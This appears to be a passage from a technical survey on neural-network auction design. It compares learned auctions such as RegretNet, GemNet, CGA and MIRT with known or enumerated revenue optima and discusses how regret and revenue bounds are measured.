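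When the maximum revenue is known, a learned auction's shortfall measures how much revenue training has missed. Revenue above the maximum means that the auction isn't truthful or that its revenue was estimated inaccurately. Researchers can also compare the learned rule with the optimal one, which matters because very different rules can earn almost the same revenue. With one buyer and two items whose values are uniformly distributed, for instance, selling only the bundle earns 99 percent of the optimum, even though the optimal menu also offers the items individually.

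### MyersonNet on a single item

Dütting and colleagues tested MyersonNet on four value distributions. The irregular one is Hartline's market with two groups of buyers.

| Value distribution | Bidders | Second-price auction, no reserve | MyersonNet | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0,1] | 3 | 0.500 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Uniform on [0,i] for bidder i | 5 | 2.025 | 2.305 | 2.314 |
| Exponential with mean 3 | 3 | 2.500 | 2.747 | 2.749 |
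| Irregular | 3 | 2.210 | 2.355 | 2.368 |

MyersonNet earned more than 99 percent of the optimum in every case. Its learned functions also had nearly the right shape for the regular distributions. They could differ from the virtual values and still give the optimal auction, because multiplying every bidder's score by the same positive number changes neither the winner nor the price. With three uniform bidders, for example, a score of 4v − 2 gives the same auction as 2v − 1. The auction depends on where each score crosses zero and how the scores compare above that point, and the learned functions nearly matched the virtual values in both respects for most bidders.

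The irregular distribution is harder because its ironed virtual value is constant for values between about 2.38 and 4.38, while MyersonNet's scores must always increase with value. The learned functions approximated the flat stretch by rising only slightly there.

Nearly flat stretches capture the benefit of ironing only if they are at different heights for different bidders. If all three bidders had the same rising function, however flat, the highest value would always win, and the auction would be a second-price auction with a reserve. With the best reserve, 2, that earns 2.344. Ironing raises it to 2.375, the exact optimum. (The table's slightly lower 2.368 appears to be an average over sampled values.) When the heights differ, one bidder beats another almost regardless of which has the higher value in that range. This imitates breaking ties in a fixed order, which earns as much as breaking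 them by coin toss.

MyersonNet's 2.355 is slightly above 2.344, so it may capture part of this gain. But that figure is an average over only 1,000 test sets of values and can easily be off by 0.04. Wang and colleagues trained GemNet on the same problem and report revenue of 2.346. That is 99 percent of the optimum, but also about what a seller could earn from a reserve price without ironing.

### One buyer and two items

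Dütting and colleagues compared RochetNet and RegretNet with optima from five earlier theoretical results for one buyer and two items. The first row of their results table covers two items with uniformly distributed values. The optimal revenue in that case is 0.549, which the paper rounds to 0.550.

| Values of the two items | Buyer wants | Optimum | RochetNet | RegretNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both uniform on [0,1] | Both items | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.554 |
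| Uniform on [4,16] and on [4,7] | Both items | 9.781 | 9.779 | 9.734 |
| Uniform over all pairs adding up to at most 1 | Both items | 0.388 | 0.388 | 0.392 |
| Both uniform on [0,1] | Only one item | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Both uniform on [2,3] | Only one item | 2.137 | 2.136 | 2.137 |

RochetNet's revenue was within 0.001 of the optimum in four of the five cases and 0.002 below it in the other. RegretNet's regret was below 0.001 in all five. Its revenue was 0.5 percent below the optimum in the second case and up to 1 percent above it in the first and third.

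The learned rules also resembled the optimal ones. Neither network had any built-in information about bundling, but both learned the regions of values in which the optimal menu sells one item, two or none. RochetNet's boundaries between these regions were sharper. In RegretNet's auctions, the probability of a sale rises gradually near a boundary instead of jumping as it does in the optimal auction.

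### How a tiny regret can bring in much more revenue

In the earlier one-item example, the extra revenue of 0.005 equaled the expected regret. Blurred boundaries can make the extra revenue many times larger than the regret, so regret could still explain RegretNet's extra 0.004, even though its measured regret was below 0.001.

In another example with one item and one uniform buyer, the probability of sale rises steadily from 0 at a bid of 0.4 to 1 at a bid of 0.6. If payments make honest bidding optimal, the buyer's expected gain grows with their value at a rate equal to the probability of sale, and the auction earns 0.247. The seller could charge more, so that between values of 0.4 and 0.6 the gain grows at the probability of sale minus 0.1, or not at all where this is negative. An honest buyer with a value above 0.6 would then pay 0.519 instead of 0.5, and revenue under honest bidding would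 rise to 0.256.

No buyer can gain more than 0.001 by lying. Those with values above 0.62 or below 0.4 can't gain at all, so expected regret is about 0.0002. Revenue exceeds the maximum by 0.006, roughly thirty times the expected regret. The small overcharges add up along the stretch, so a buyer at the top pays for all of them, but no single lie recovers more than a fraction of the total.

The buyer's best lie is to shade their bid by at most 0.02. If buyers do so, revenue falls to 0.246, less than a fixed price of 0.5 would earn. The extra revenue therefore depends on buyers bidding truthfully even though they could gain 0.001 by lying.

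The gap can be much wider. For the irregular distribution with three bidders, Wang and colleagues report that RegretNet earned revenue of 2.531, 7 percent above the optimum, with a measured regret of 0.0078. They warn that the true regret may be higher. Without Myerson's optimum for comparison, RegretNet's 2.531 would look like a clear improvement on GemNet's 2.346.

### Several bidders and two items

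Until recently, Yao's formulas were almost the only exact results for testing truthful auctions with several bidders and items. Wang and colleagues used cases with two bidders and two items, where each value is 3 with probability 0.3 and a higher number otherwise. The table also shows what the seller would earn by running Myerson's auction separately for each item.

| Higher value | Separate Myerson auctions | GemNet before price changes | GemNet | RegretNet | Optimum |
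|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12.740 | 12.708 | 12.740 | 12.805 | 12.740 |
| 5 | 9.100 | 9.144 | 9.150 | 9.174 | 9.150 |
| 4 | 7.400 | 7.474 | 7.477 | 7.502 | 7.477 |
| 3.5 | 6.700 | 6.719 | 6.722 | 6.680 | 6.722 |

GemNet matches the optimum in all four cases. Its price changes were designed to remove conflicts, but they also raised revenue. Wang and colleagues found that, in the case they examined most closely, training had produced the right allocation but slightly wrong prices. RegretNet earns more than the optimum in three cases, with measured regret between 0.005 and 0.01. In the fourth, it earns less than the separate auctions.

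Some of these tests are easier than they look. If the higher value is 7, the optimal auction charges 7 for each item, so GemNet only had to find two reserve prices. In the other cases, separate auctions already earn about 99 percent of the optimum or more. Wang and colleagues report much lower figures for separate auctions, such as 5.46 when the higher value is 4. Those figures can't be right, because they also report 6.98 for a second-price auction without a reserve, and Myerson's auction can't earn less than that.

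In the first case, Wang and colleagues also tested a learned affine maximizer, a type of truthful auction that adds a fixed bonus or penalty to the total bid for each possible allocation and picks the allocation with the highest result. It earned only 10.29, and they attribute such shortfalls to the limited range of auctions that affine maximizers can represent. But an affine maximizer with a penalty of just under 7 for each item sold, which amounts to a reserve price of just under 7, would have earned almost 12.74, so training must have failed to find this better auction.

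### From known cases to unknown ones

These results, published between 2017 and 2024, showed that networks can find optimal auctions in small problems. Researchers have since begun to use networks to learn upper bounds on revenue, in addition to learning auctions. In *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) trained a network to find an upper bound on the revenue of any DSIC auction. They also tested their method on problems with known optima. The bound matched Yao's formulas, and for one buyer with two uniform items it was 0.552, against an optimum of 0.549.

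Learned auctions could also be tested against other known optima. Okada and Mikami's explicit auction for two bidders and two items would be a harder test than Yao's cases because the bidders' values are continuous. Testing on the recent extensions of Yao's work would show whether a design still finds the optimum as the number of items grows.

Success on a known case is stronger evidence about unknown cases when less of the solution was built into the network's design. MyersonNet's structure comes from Myerson's theorem, so its results show that training can find good scores, but they give little evidence about whether a network could discover an unfamiliar kind of auction. RegretNet and RochetNet provide better evidence of that, since they learned to bundle items although bundling wasn't built into their designs.

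The solved cases are also unusually simple. RochetNet's test problems have optimal menus with only a few options, which is partly why theorists could solve them. Some multi-item problems have optimal menus that are very large or depend on delicate lotteries, and a network that finds a short menu may still fail to find one of these. Training can also stop at an auction that small changes to the weights wouldn't improve, even though a very different auction would earn more. Avoiding this in a solved problem doesn't guarantee that training will avoid it in a new one.

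A researcher who knows the optimal revenue can also tune the penalty on regret until the learned auction's revenue matches it. A new problem has no such target, and a weaker penalty can raise revenue just by allowing more regret.

Learned auctions can also help theorists study unsolved cases. Dütting and colleagues used RochetNet to examine a conjecture that, for one buyer and two items with independent uniform values, the pairs of values at which the buyer gains nothing always form a pentagon, possibly with some sides of length zero. With values on [0,1], the buyer gains nothing if neither value is above 2/3 and their sum is at most 0.862, which is a pentagon. The menus RochetNet learned for other uniform distributions fit the same pattern. This doesn't prove the conjecture, but a clear exception would have given theorists a specific menu to check.

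Truthful designs have an advantage for a seller regardless of how well they did in the known cases. If GemNet earns 0.878 in a setting with no known optimum, the seller can expect to earn about that much, because bidders have no reason to misreport their values. RegretNet's reported revenue could be above or below the true maximum, and the seller might not receive it once bidders learn to bid strategically.

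## Computing the optimum by enumeration

To measure how close a learned auction comes to the optimum, researchers need to know the optimum's value. If they have no explicit formula, a computer can sometimes find the value by going through either all the possible outcomes of one auction or all the possible types of bidder.

Enumerating outcomes works when each bidder has a single value. The computer turns the bids into ironed virtual values, calculates the virtual surplus of every allocation and keeps the allocation with the highest. Myerson's theory guarantees that this choice is optimal if the seller charges the matching payments.

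A bidder's type is everything the bidder privately knows, such as a separate value for each of several items. To enumerate types, the researcher lists a finite number of them and has a solver find the allocation and payment rules that earn the most across all of them. This doesn't require virtual values, and it produces a whole auction, whereas enumerating outcomes only runs a known auction on one set of bids.

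### Listing every type

Take the earlier example of two bidders whose values are 3, 4 or 8 with equal probability. There are nine combinations of values. Each has two unknown probabilities of winning and two unknown payments, so the solver has to find 36 numbers. They must satisfy three sets of conditions:

- Neither bidder, at any of the three values, gains on average by reporting either of the other two (12 conditions).
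- Neither bidder, at any value, loses on average by taking part (6 conditions).
- For each combination of values, the probabilities of winning add up to at most 1 (9 conditions).

Expected revenue and all of these conditions are linear in the unknowns, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The maximum is 42/9, the same revenue that ironing gave, and every optimal solution gives bidders with values 3 and 4 the same average chance of winning.

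The method is also more flexible than Myerson's formula. The version in *On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (2011) covers several items and lets each bidder have a budget and a limit on how many items they want. But the size of the program grows exponentially with the number of bidders, because it depends on the number of combinations of their types. With ten bidders and ten possible values for each, there are 10 billion combinations, and the program for a single item has 200 billion unknowns. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) sets out this program for single-item auctions and notes that it is too large to be immediately useful.

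A much smaller program is enough for one item. It keeps only each bidder's average chance of winning at each value, which is 100 numbers for ten bidders with ten values each. It also needs extra conditions to rule out averages that no auction could produce. Suppose two bidders each independently have a high value half the time. They can't both always win when their value is high, because sometimes both values are high. At least one value is high with probability 3/4, so if the auction treats the bidders alike, each can win at most three-quarters of the times when its value is high.

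*Prior-independent Auctions for Risk-averse Agents* (2013) gives a program of this kind that finds the optimal single-item auction for risk-averse bidders who stop caring about gains above some limit. The program's size grows with the square of the total number of types. Myerson's auction is generally not optimal for such bidders, so enumerating types can provide a benchmark even for a single item.

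### A program that ran for 69 hours

The number of types grows quickly with the number of items. If each of three items has five possible values, a bidder has 5³ = 125 types, and two bidders have 125² = 15,625 combinations. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, which introduced RegretNet, solves the linear program for this case, with values uniform on [0,1], and calculates how large it would become on finer grids. The program requires DSIC, so its truthfulness conditions must hold for every combination of types.

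| Possible values per item | Combinations of types | Unknowns | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15,625 | 125,000 | 3.9 million |
| 6 | 46,656 | 373,000 | 20 million |
| 7 | 117,649 | 941,000 | 81 million |

The program with five values per item took a commercial solver 69 hours. A finer version was still unsolved after more than a week of computing. RegretNet took about nine hours to train on the same problem.

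To run the solver's auction on continuous values, the team rounded each value to the nearest one on the grid. The auction earned 1.53, compared with 1.291 for RegretNet, but 1.53 is not the optimum for values uniform on [0,1] because the auction was neither truthful nor individually rational on the unrounded values. Its average regret was 0.019, while RegretNet's was below 0.001. Honest bidders sometimes paid more than their items were worth to them, and these losses averaged 0.027 per bidder, counting cases without a loss as zero.

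### How a grid changes the answer

Rounding can inflate the computed revenue, even with one item and one buyer. Suppose the buyer's value is uniform on [0,1] and the researcher rounds it up to the next tenth. The grid then has ten equally likely values, from 0.1 to 1. On the grid, a price of 0.5 sells with probability 0.6, because six of the ten values are at least 0.5, so the solver computes an expected revenue of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The real buyer accepts that price only half the time, so the seller's expected revenue is 0.25 and the solver's answer is 20 percent too high.

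The overstatement shrinks as the grid gets finer. With an even number N of grid points, the solver's answer is

1/4 + 1/(2N),

so 100 points give 0.255. A grid this fine is easy for one buyer and one item. For two bidders and three items, it would have 100⁶, or a trillion, combinations of types.

Rounding to the nearest grid point reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With ten grid points at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the best price is 0.55 and the solver reports revenue of 0.275. If the seller also rounds the buyer's report to the nearest grid point, a buyer with value 0.51 is treated as having value 0.55 and pays 0.04 more than the item is worth to them. Honest bidders can lose money in the solver's three-item auction for the same reason.

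Rounding values down to the nearest tenth gives exactly 0.25 in the one-buyer example. For a single item, the true optimum is always at least the result from rounding down and at most the result from rounding up.

Even rounding down can give bidders a reason to lie if there are several items. Suppose a buyer wants only one of two items, values them at 0.59 and 0.51, and can buy either for 0.5. Both values round down to 0.5, so the two items tie and the auction might sell the buyer the second one, for a gain of 0.01. By reporting 0.5 and 0.4 instead, the buyer gets the first item and gains 0.09.

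*Simple and Nearly Optimal Multi-Item Auctions* (2012) accepts approximate truthfulness of this kind to find good auctions without lotteries. A linear program may choose any probability between 0 and 1. Ruling out lotteries requires every probability to be 0 or 1, which turns the linear program into an integer program, generally a much harder problem to solve. Rounding values down to multiples of a small number keeps the integer program small when there are few bidders and items.

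### Listing every outcome

Enumerating outcomes needs no grid because it uses the actual bids. For a single item and n bidders, there are only n + 1 outcomes, including the one where the seller keeps the item. The list becomes long when the seller must rank several winners, as in advertising.

Suppose a page has two ad slots and three advertisers, A, B and C, who value a click at 1.50, 1.45 and 1.30. All three values come from a uniform distribution on [0,2], so the virtual values are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6. An ad normally gets 10 clicks per 100 page views in the top slot and 8 in the second. But A and B sell similar shoes, and each gets 40 percent fewer clicks when both appear. There are six ways to fill both slots:

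| Top slot | Second slot | Virtual surplus per 100 views |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 14.8 |
| C | A | 14.0 |
| B | C | 13.8 |
| C | B | 13.2 |
| A | B | 10.3 |
| B | A | 10.2 |

The optimal auction shows A and then C, although B values a click more than C does. An auction that ranked the ads separately would show A and B and get much less virtual surplus.

The payments require further comparisons. If A's virtual value fell below 0.9, showing B and C would be better, so A pays 1.45 per click. C only has to beat the 10.3 that A and B would produce together, so it pays about 1.02.

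### Ads on Taobao

Zhu and colleagues, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba, studied this problem with data from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. They call their learned auction the Contextual Generative Auction (CGA). Users compare the ads they see, so an ad's click rate can depend on which other ads appear and in what order. In Taobao's data, an ad's predicted click rate doesn't always fall as it moves down the page. If an auction gives higher slots to higher bids, raising a bid could therefore bring fewer clicks, which gives the bidder a reason to bid less.

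The Myerson-style optimum picks the ordering with the highest virtual surplus, which is the sum of each displayed ad's ironed virtual value multiplied by its click rate in that ordering. An advertiser's expected clicks then never fall as the bid rises, for the same reason that any exact maximization is monotone, even if the ad sometimes moves to a lower slot. If Θᵢ(t) is advertiser i's click rate after a bid of t, with the other bids unchanged, an advertiser who bids bᵢ pays

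bᵢ − (1/Θᵢ(bᵢ)) ∫₀^bᵢ Θᵢ(t) dt

per click. This is Myerson's payment formula with clicks in place of the probability of winning, divided by the click rate because advertisers pay per click. In the example with three ads, C's click rate is zero for bids below about 1.02 and 8 percent from there up to its bid of 1.30. The formula gives 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02, as before.

With n candidate ads and k slots, the number of orderings is

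n!/(n − k)!.

With 30 ads and three slots, there are 30 × 29 × 28 = 24,360 orderings, which a computer can check in an experiment. A live auction on Taobao has about 50 candidates and five slots, or about 254 million orderings. Computing the payments adds to the work because the integral depends on which ordering would win at many lower bids. According to *EGA-V2* (2025), an earlier advertising system called NMA enumerated every allocation but was too slow for live use.

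CGA replaces the enumeration with three neural networks, which Zhu and colleagues train in this order:

1. The evaluator predicts click rates for a complete ordering. It starts from Taobao's existing estimate for each ad and multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 2 that depends on the other ads and their positions. It learns from records of which ads users saw and clicked.
2. The generator fills the slots from top to bottom. For each slot, it scores the remaining ads in light of those it has already placed and picks the highest. In training, its reward for an ad is the virtual surplus of the whole ordering minus what the other ads would produce without it, according to the evaluator.
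3. The payment network charges each displayed advertiser a fraction of the bid. Its training rewards revenue and penalizes ex-post regret, as RegretNet's does.

With 30 ads and three slots, the generator calculates 30 + 29 + 28 = 87 scores instead of comparing 24,360 orderings. With 50 ads and five slots, it calculates 240. It needs fewer calculations because it commits to each ad before considering what could follow it, but this means it can miss the best ordering. Training with the evaluator's scores for complete orderings is meant to teach it which early choices lead to high-scoring orderings.

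### The results against the enumerated optimum

Zhu and colleagues trained CGA on 500,000 Taobao auctions from January 2024 and tested it on another 100,000. They kept the real ads and users but replaced the bids with values drawn from a distribution they assigned to each advertiser based on the ad's features. They did this to keep errors in estimated value distributions out of the comparison. One experiment used uniform distributions and the other used exponential ones.

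The table compares CGA with the enumerated optimum and five other auctions. GSP, the generalized second-price auction, ranks ads by bid times click rate and ignores the other ads. DNA and SW-VCG are learned auctions that take account of which ads are candidates but not their final order. EdgeNet, also learned, takes account of the ads it has already placed. VCG, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, picks the ordering with the highest total value and charges each advertiser for the loss they cause the others. Revenue is per 1,000 ad displays, and regret is the gain from misreporting relative to the gain from honest bidding.

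| Auction | Revenue, uniform values | Regret | Revenue, exponential values | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSP | 1141 | 14.7% | 1179 | 18.3% |
| DNA | 1196 | 8.4% | 1257 | 10.1% |
| SW-VCG | 1191 | 5.6% | 1248 | 7.4% |
| EdgeNet | 1206 | 4.9% | 1267 | 6.7% |
| VCG | 1086 | 0 | 1322 (disputed below) | 0 |
| CGA | 1264 | 2.1% | 1343 | 3.7% |
| Enumerated optimum | 1318 | 0 | 1416 | 0 |

CGA earned 95.9 percent of the optimum with uniform values and 94.9 percent with exponential values. It got about 2 percent fewer clicks than the optimum in both experiments and earned 2 to 3 percent less per click.

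The paper's two VCG figures for exponential values can't both be right. It gives revenue of 1321.85 and describes this as 15.8 percent below CGA's, but 1321.85 is only 1.6 percent below CGA's 1343.07. The revenue figure is probably the misprint, because a 15.8 percent shortfall, which would mean revenue of about 1131, would fit the uniform case, where VCG earned 14.1 percent less than CGA. If VCG did earn 1322, it would reach 93 percent of the optimum, and CGA would have little advantage, since VCG is exactly truthful and needs no value distributions.

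Using the uniform values, Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of CGA to see how much each contributed. Revenue fell by 3.9 percent when Taobao's existing click estimates replaced the evaluator. When the generator and payment network were trained together instead of one after the other, revenue fell by 6.5 percent and regret rose to 10.5 percent.

When the generator's training used plain bids instead of virtual values, revenue fell by only 2.6 percent. This version needs no estimate of the value distributions to choose its orderings. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the other advertisers' bids may supply some of the missing information. Competition may also have limited the loss, because with 30 candidates the winners usually have high values, and near the top of a uniform distribution the virtual value is close to the value.

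In a live test in August 2023, CGA handled 2 percent of Taobao's traffic for a week. It earned 3.2 percent more per display than DNA, the existing system, and users clicked 1.4 percent more often. Sales through the ads rose by 6.4 percent, and each request took about 3 milliseconds longer. In the experiments with preset values, CGA's advantage over DNA was about 6 to 7 percent. The live test is better evidence that CGA raises revenue in practice, but it can't show how close CGA comes to the optimum, because nobody knows the advertisers' true values. A week also gives advertisers little time to learn how to bid under a new system.

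### What the 95 percent measures

Zhu and colleagues say that CGA earns about 95 percent of the maximum revenue. GSP already earns 87 percent of the optimum with uniform values and 83 percent with exponential values, so a learned auction has little room to do better. CGA closes about half of the gap between the optimum and EdgeNet, the best earlier learned auction.

CGA and the enumerated optimum use the same click predictor, which also determines the revenue of both, so comparing them is a fair test of how much revenue the faster search and the learned payments lose. But the optimum is only the best ordering according to the predictor, which is informative but far from perfect. It ranks a clicked ad above an unclicked one 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 73.7 percent for the version that ignores the other ads.

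Prediction errors also make the enumerated optimum look better than it is, because a search through every ordering tends to select those whose click rates the predictor overestimates. If all 24,360 orderings were equally good and their predicted revenues had independent errors of about 1 percent, the ordering with the highest prediction would look about 4 percent better than it was. The effect on Taobao should be smaller, since orderings differ in quality and those that share ads also share errors. But CGA's shortfall is only 4 to 5 percent, so its shortfall with real users could be noticeably different.

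CGA and the optimum both use the exact preset value distributions, so the 95 percent figure also excludes any revenue that a platform would lose by estimating those distributions badly.

The uniform and exponential distributions are also regular, so ironing changes nothing in these experiments, even though Zhu and colleagues define their optimum with ironed virtual values. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about how CGA performs when virtual values need ironing, as in a market that mixes two kinds of buyer.

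The definition of the optimum also requires every slot to contain an ad. Myerson's auction can leave an item unsold, and a platform might earn more by leaving a slot empty if the ad that would fill it has a negative virtual value or takes clicks from the other ads. Negative virtual values should rarely matter with 30 candidates. If all their values came from one exponential distribution, fewer than three would have a positive virtual value in only about one auction in 6,000.

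The regret figures are lower bounds. To measure regret, Zhu and colleagues multiplied each bid by 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2. A multiple of 1 is the honest bid, so they tested nine lies, each of which changed the bid by at least 20 percent. In the earlier example of a blurred sale to one uniform buyer, the most profitable lie lowered the bid by at most 0.02, so testing these nine lies would have found no regret. Zhu and colleagues also measured regret only for advertisers whose ads appeared, which leaves out losing bidders who could have gained by overbidding.

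If advertisers exploited this regret, the platform's revenue could be above or below 95 percent of the optimum. The comparison also covers only three slots. On Taobao's five-slot pages, enumeration is too slow to provide a benchmark in real time.

### Whole feeds of ads and posts

Later systems also account for the ordinary search results or posts around the ads, which makes enumeration even harder. *NGA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local-services company. NGA fills ten slots from 30 ads and 20 unpaid items, keeping the unpaid items in a fixed order. There are about 109 trillion ways to fill ten slots with ads alone, and the paper doesn't compare NGA with an enumerated optimum.

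In tests on recorded data, NGA earned 2.2 percent more than CGA, and its regret was 2.9 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for CGA. This comparison may favor NGA because the results were calculated with NGA's own reward model, and its generator was trained to score well on that model. In a live test on 2 percent of traffic, NGA earned 1.9 percent more per display than a version of CGA adapted to Meituan's business.

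Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues (2026), in *MIRT*, let the order of the posts change too. Their main example is a feed of 24 items, made up of six ads chosen from ten and 18 posts. To build a feed with m of M ads and n of N posts, a platform chooses the ads, chooses the posts and arranges them all, so the number of possible feeds is

C(M, m) × C(N, n) × (m + n)!,

where C(M, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from M. In the main example this is 210 × 1 × 24!, or about 1.3 × 10²⁶. A computer that scored a billion feeds a second would need about four billion years to check them all.

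MIRT, short for Maximal-in-Range Transformer, enumerates a short list instead. A neural network first builds a list of, for example, 32 or 256 candidate feeds without seeing any bids. The auction then uses the bids to pick the feed with the highest welfare, which is the advertisers' total value from clicks plus a measure of what users gain from the posts. Each advertiser pays the loss their presence causes everyone else, as in VCG, but calculated only over the feeds on the list.

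This auction is exactly truthful. An advertiser's gain after payment equals the total welfare of the chosen feed minus an amount that the advertiser can't affect. Each advertiser therefore wants the feed on the list with the highest true welfare, and gets it by bidding honestly. If the list depended on the bids, an advertiser could gain by changing which feeds were on it.

The network's few feeds have to serve many possible bids. In training, Elahi and colleagues draw eight sets of bids for each list and reward the network for the welfare of the best feed under each set, so a feed that is poor for most bids can still be worth including if it is excellent for some.

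MIRT was tested in a simulated market where an ad's click rate rises if the post just above it is on a similar topic. The click rates were chosen for the simulation, so the results contain no prediction error. CGA and NGA were also rebuilt for this market.

| Method | Welfare | Revenue | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 random feeds | 27.16 | 2.05 | 0 |
| Adapted CGA | 31.08 | 3.13 | 10.5% |
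| Adapted NGA | 31.10 | 2.41 | 11.2% |
| MIRT, 32 feeds | 32.02 | 2.26 | 0 |
| MIRT, 256 feeds | 32.50 | 2.80 | 0 |
| Beam search | 32.20 | – | – |

MIRT produced more welfare than the adapted versions of CGA and NGA. The adapted CGA earned more revenue if advertisers bid honestly, but its regret was above 10 percent, so they would have had good reason to misreport their values.

This regret is several times higher than in the original papers, but it doesn't show that those papers were wrong. The original CGA arranged only ads and the original NGA kept unpaid items in a fixed order, while the adapted versions had to order ads and posts together. Elahi and colleagues also measured regret differently, using 20 possible bids for each advertiser. Their versions of CGA and NGA had about 200,000 adjustable weights or fewer, while MIRT had 1.38 million. They say they tuned both systems toward lower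 regret and that reducing it further hurt performance. They acknowledge that other settings might achieve low regret without this loss, and that their search could have missed profitable misreports.

The weight of the regret penalty also had a large effect on reported revenue. In the same market, the adapted CGA earned 3.13 with a weight of 1,000 and 4.93, or 58 percent more, with a weight of 1.

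### Beam search in place of the optimum

Elahi and colleagues could not enumerate every feed, so they used beam search as their benchmark. Beam search takes the bids as input and builds a feed one item at a time, keeping only the eight best partial feeds at each step. It can't serve as a truthful auction because, as with other approximate searches, a higher bid may get an advertiser fewer clicks.

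Beam search can also miss the best feed. Placing a hiking post early may look like a poor choice until an ad for hiking boots follows it and gets more clicks. By then, the search may have discarded that partial feed.

MIRT with 256 feeds reached average welfare of 32.50, above beam search's 32.20. No auction can exceed the true maximum, so beam search must have fallen short of it. Beam search did better in other versions of the market. When an ad got a fixed boost from any sufficiently similar post nearby, beam search reached 35.58 and MIRT 34.47. In the largest problem, with nine ads and 27 posts in each feed, beam search reached 49.5 and MIRT 47.9.

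MIRT thus reached 101 percent of the benchmark in the main example and 97 percent in the largest problem, but these are not percentages of the optimum. The platform could show any feed that beam search finds, so that feed's welfare is a lower bound on the maximum. Researchers need an upper bound to know how much room for improvement remains.

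## Bounding revenue where no optimum can be computed

When researchers can't compute the optimal revenue, they can still bound it from above and below. Any truthful auction's revenue is a lower bound, but an upper bound needs a proof that covers every truthful auction.

### Item-wise and bundled Myerson

The usual lower bounds come from two simple auctions. Item-wise Myerson runs Myerson's auction separately for each item, and bundled Myerson runs it once for all the items as a single bundle. Both satisfy DSIC and IR, so a seller has no reason to use a learned auction that earns less than either. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* reports that RegretNet and a related network sometimes earned less than Myerson's auctions when training allowed very little regret.

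The significance of beating these baselines depends on which is stronger. Dütting and colleagues tested a setting with one buyer and ten items, with each value drawn uniformly from [0,1].

| Auction | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Item-wise Myerson | 2.495 |
| Bundled Myerson | 3.457 |
| RochetNet | 3.459 |
| RegretNet | 3.461 |

RegretNet earned 39 percent more than item-wise Myerson but only 0.1 percent more than bundled Myerson. Item-wise Myerson earns 0.25 on each item, as Babaioff and colleagues calculate, or 2.5 in total. The table's 2.495 is an average over sampled buyers. With ten items, the sum of the values is so predictable that a bundle price of about 3.9 sells 88 percent of the time. The 39 percent gain therefore shows that RegretNet learned to bundle, which a seller could have done by setting a single price for all ten items.

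The other 0.004 is too small to interpret. RegretNet's measured regret of just under 0.003 could account for it. Average revenue from 10,000 test buyers also has a standard error of about 0.013, although testing every auction on the same buyers would cancel much of this noise.

These baselines also provide little information about how far RegretNet is from the optimum. The ten items are together worth 5 to the buyer on average, and no auction can earn more than that, so RegretNet earns at least 69 percent of the optimum. *A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design* (Cai, Devanur and Weinberg, 2018) cites a guarantee by Babaioff and colleagues that, with one buyer, the better of the two baselines earns at least a sixth of the optimum. Here that guarantee shows only that the optimum is at most 20.7, about four times what the items are worth. Cai, Devanur and Weinberg advise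 treating such guarantees as qualitative evidence about which simple auctions are safer to use.

Item-wise Myerson is harder to beat when there are more bidders. For ten items with uniform values, it earns 5.31 with three bidders and 6.72 with five. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that RegretNet earned 5.54 and 6.76 in these settings, so its advantage fell from 4 percent to less than 1 percent.

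### A 13 percent gain over a weaker baseline

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes gains of up to 13 percent over item-wise Myerson in sequential combinatorial auctions, a result from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Combinatorial Auctions* (Ravindranath, Feng and colleagues, 2024). In these auctions the seller visits the bidders in a fixed order and offers each one a menu of prices for bundles of the remaining items. Bidders can't affect their own menu, so the auction is truthful.

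The seller has to weigh each payment against what the same items might earn from later bidders. Ravindranath and colleagues therefore start with the last bidder and work backward, learning a menu for every set of items that might remain. When they train an earlier bidder's menu, they add to each bundle's price the revenue they expect from the items left over. With ten bidders and ten items, this method needs 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 menus. A faster version, in which one network produces all the menus, earned almost the same revenue after 20 minutes of training instead of several hours.

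The 13 percent gain was for ten bidders and ten items, with an independent value for every bundle. The value of a bundle of k items was drawn uniformly between 0 and √k. The learned auction earned 7.01, compared with 6.20 from selling the items individually. With 20 bidders, the gain was 1.4 percent.

The baseline also visits the bidders one after another, whereas in the usual item-wise Myerson they all compete at once. The difference is large when a bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of the item values. With ten bidders, ten items and uniform values, the sequential baseline earned 7.41 and the learned auction 7.60. Ten ordinary Myerson auctions would earn 8.18. The learned auction thus earned 2.6 percent more than its baseline but 7 percent less than the usual item-wise Myerson. The same comparison isn't possible for the 13 percent figure, because a bidder's value for one item in that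 setting depends on which others they receive.

### Searches that miss the best lie

Sequential menus and Myerson's auctions are exactly truthful, but RegretNet and similar networks have only a measured regret. This is a lower bound on their true regret, because the search for profitable misreports tests only some of the possible misreports.

Suppose a bidder gains from a lie only if the reports for two particular items each fall in a range that covers a tenth of the possible values. Elsewhere, small changes in the reports don't change the bidder's gain, so the search has no direction to follow. A random starting point falls in both ranges 1 percent of the time. A search with one starting point will almost always miss the lie, and one with 1,000 will almost certainly find it.

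In January 2026, You and colleagues found that published searches differed greatly in thoroughness. RegretNet's search used 1,000 starting points and 2,000 steps, while the search for RegretFormer, introduced in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, used one starting point and 1,000 steps. The search for ALGnet, introduced in *Auction learning as a two-player game* (Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg, 2020), used 300 starting points and 300 much smaller steps.

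You et al. first swapped these settings between the networks, using three bidders and ten items. RegretFormer's measured regret was 0.005 with its own settings and 0.144 with ALGnet's. It was only 0.011 with RegretNet's settings, which had the most starting points but larger steps, so step size probably mattered a great deal.

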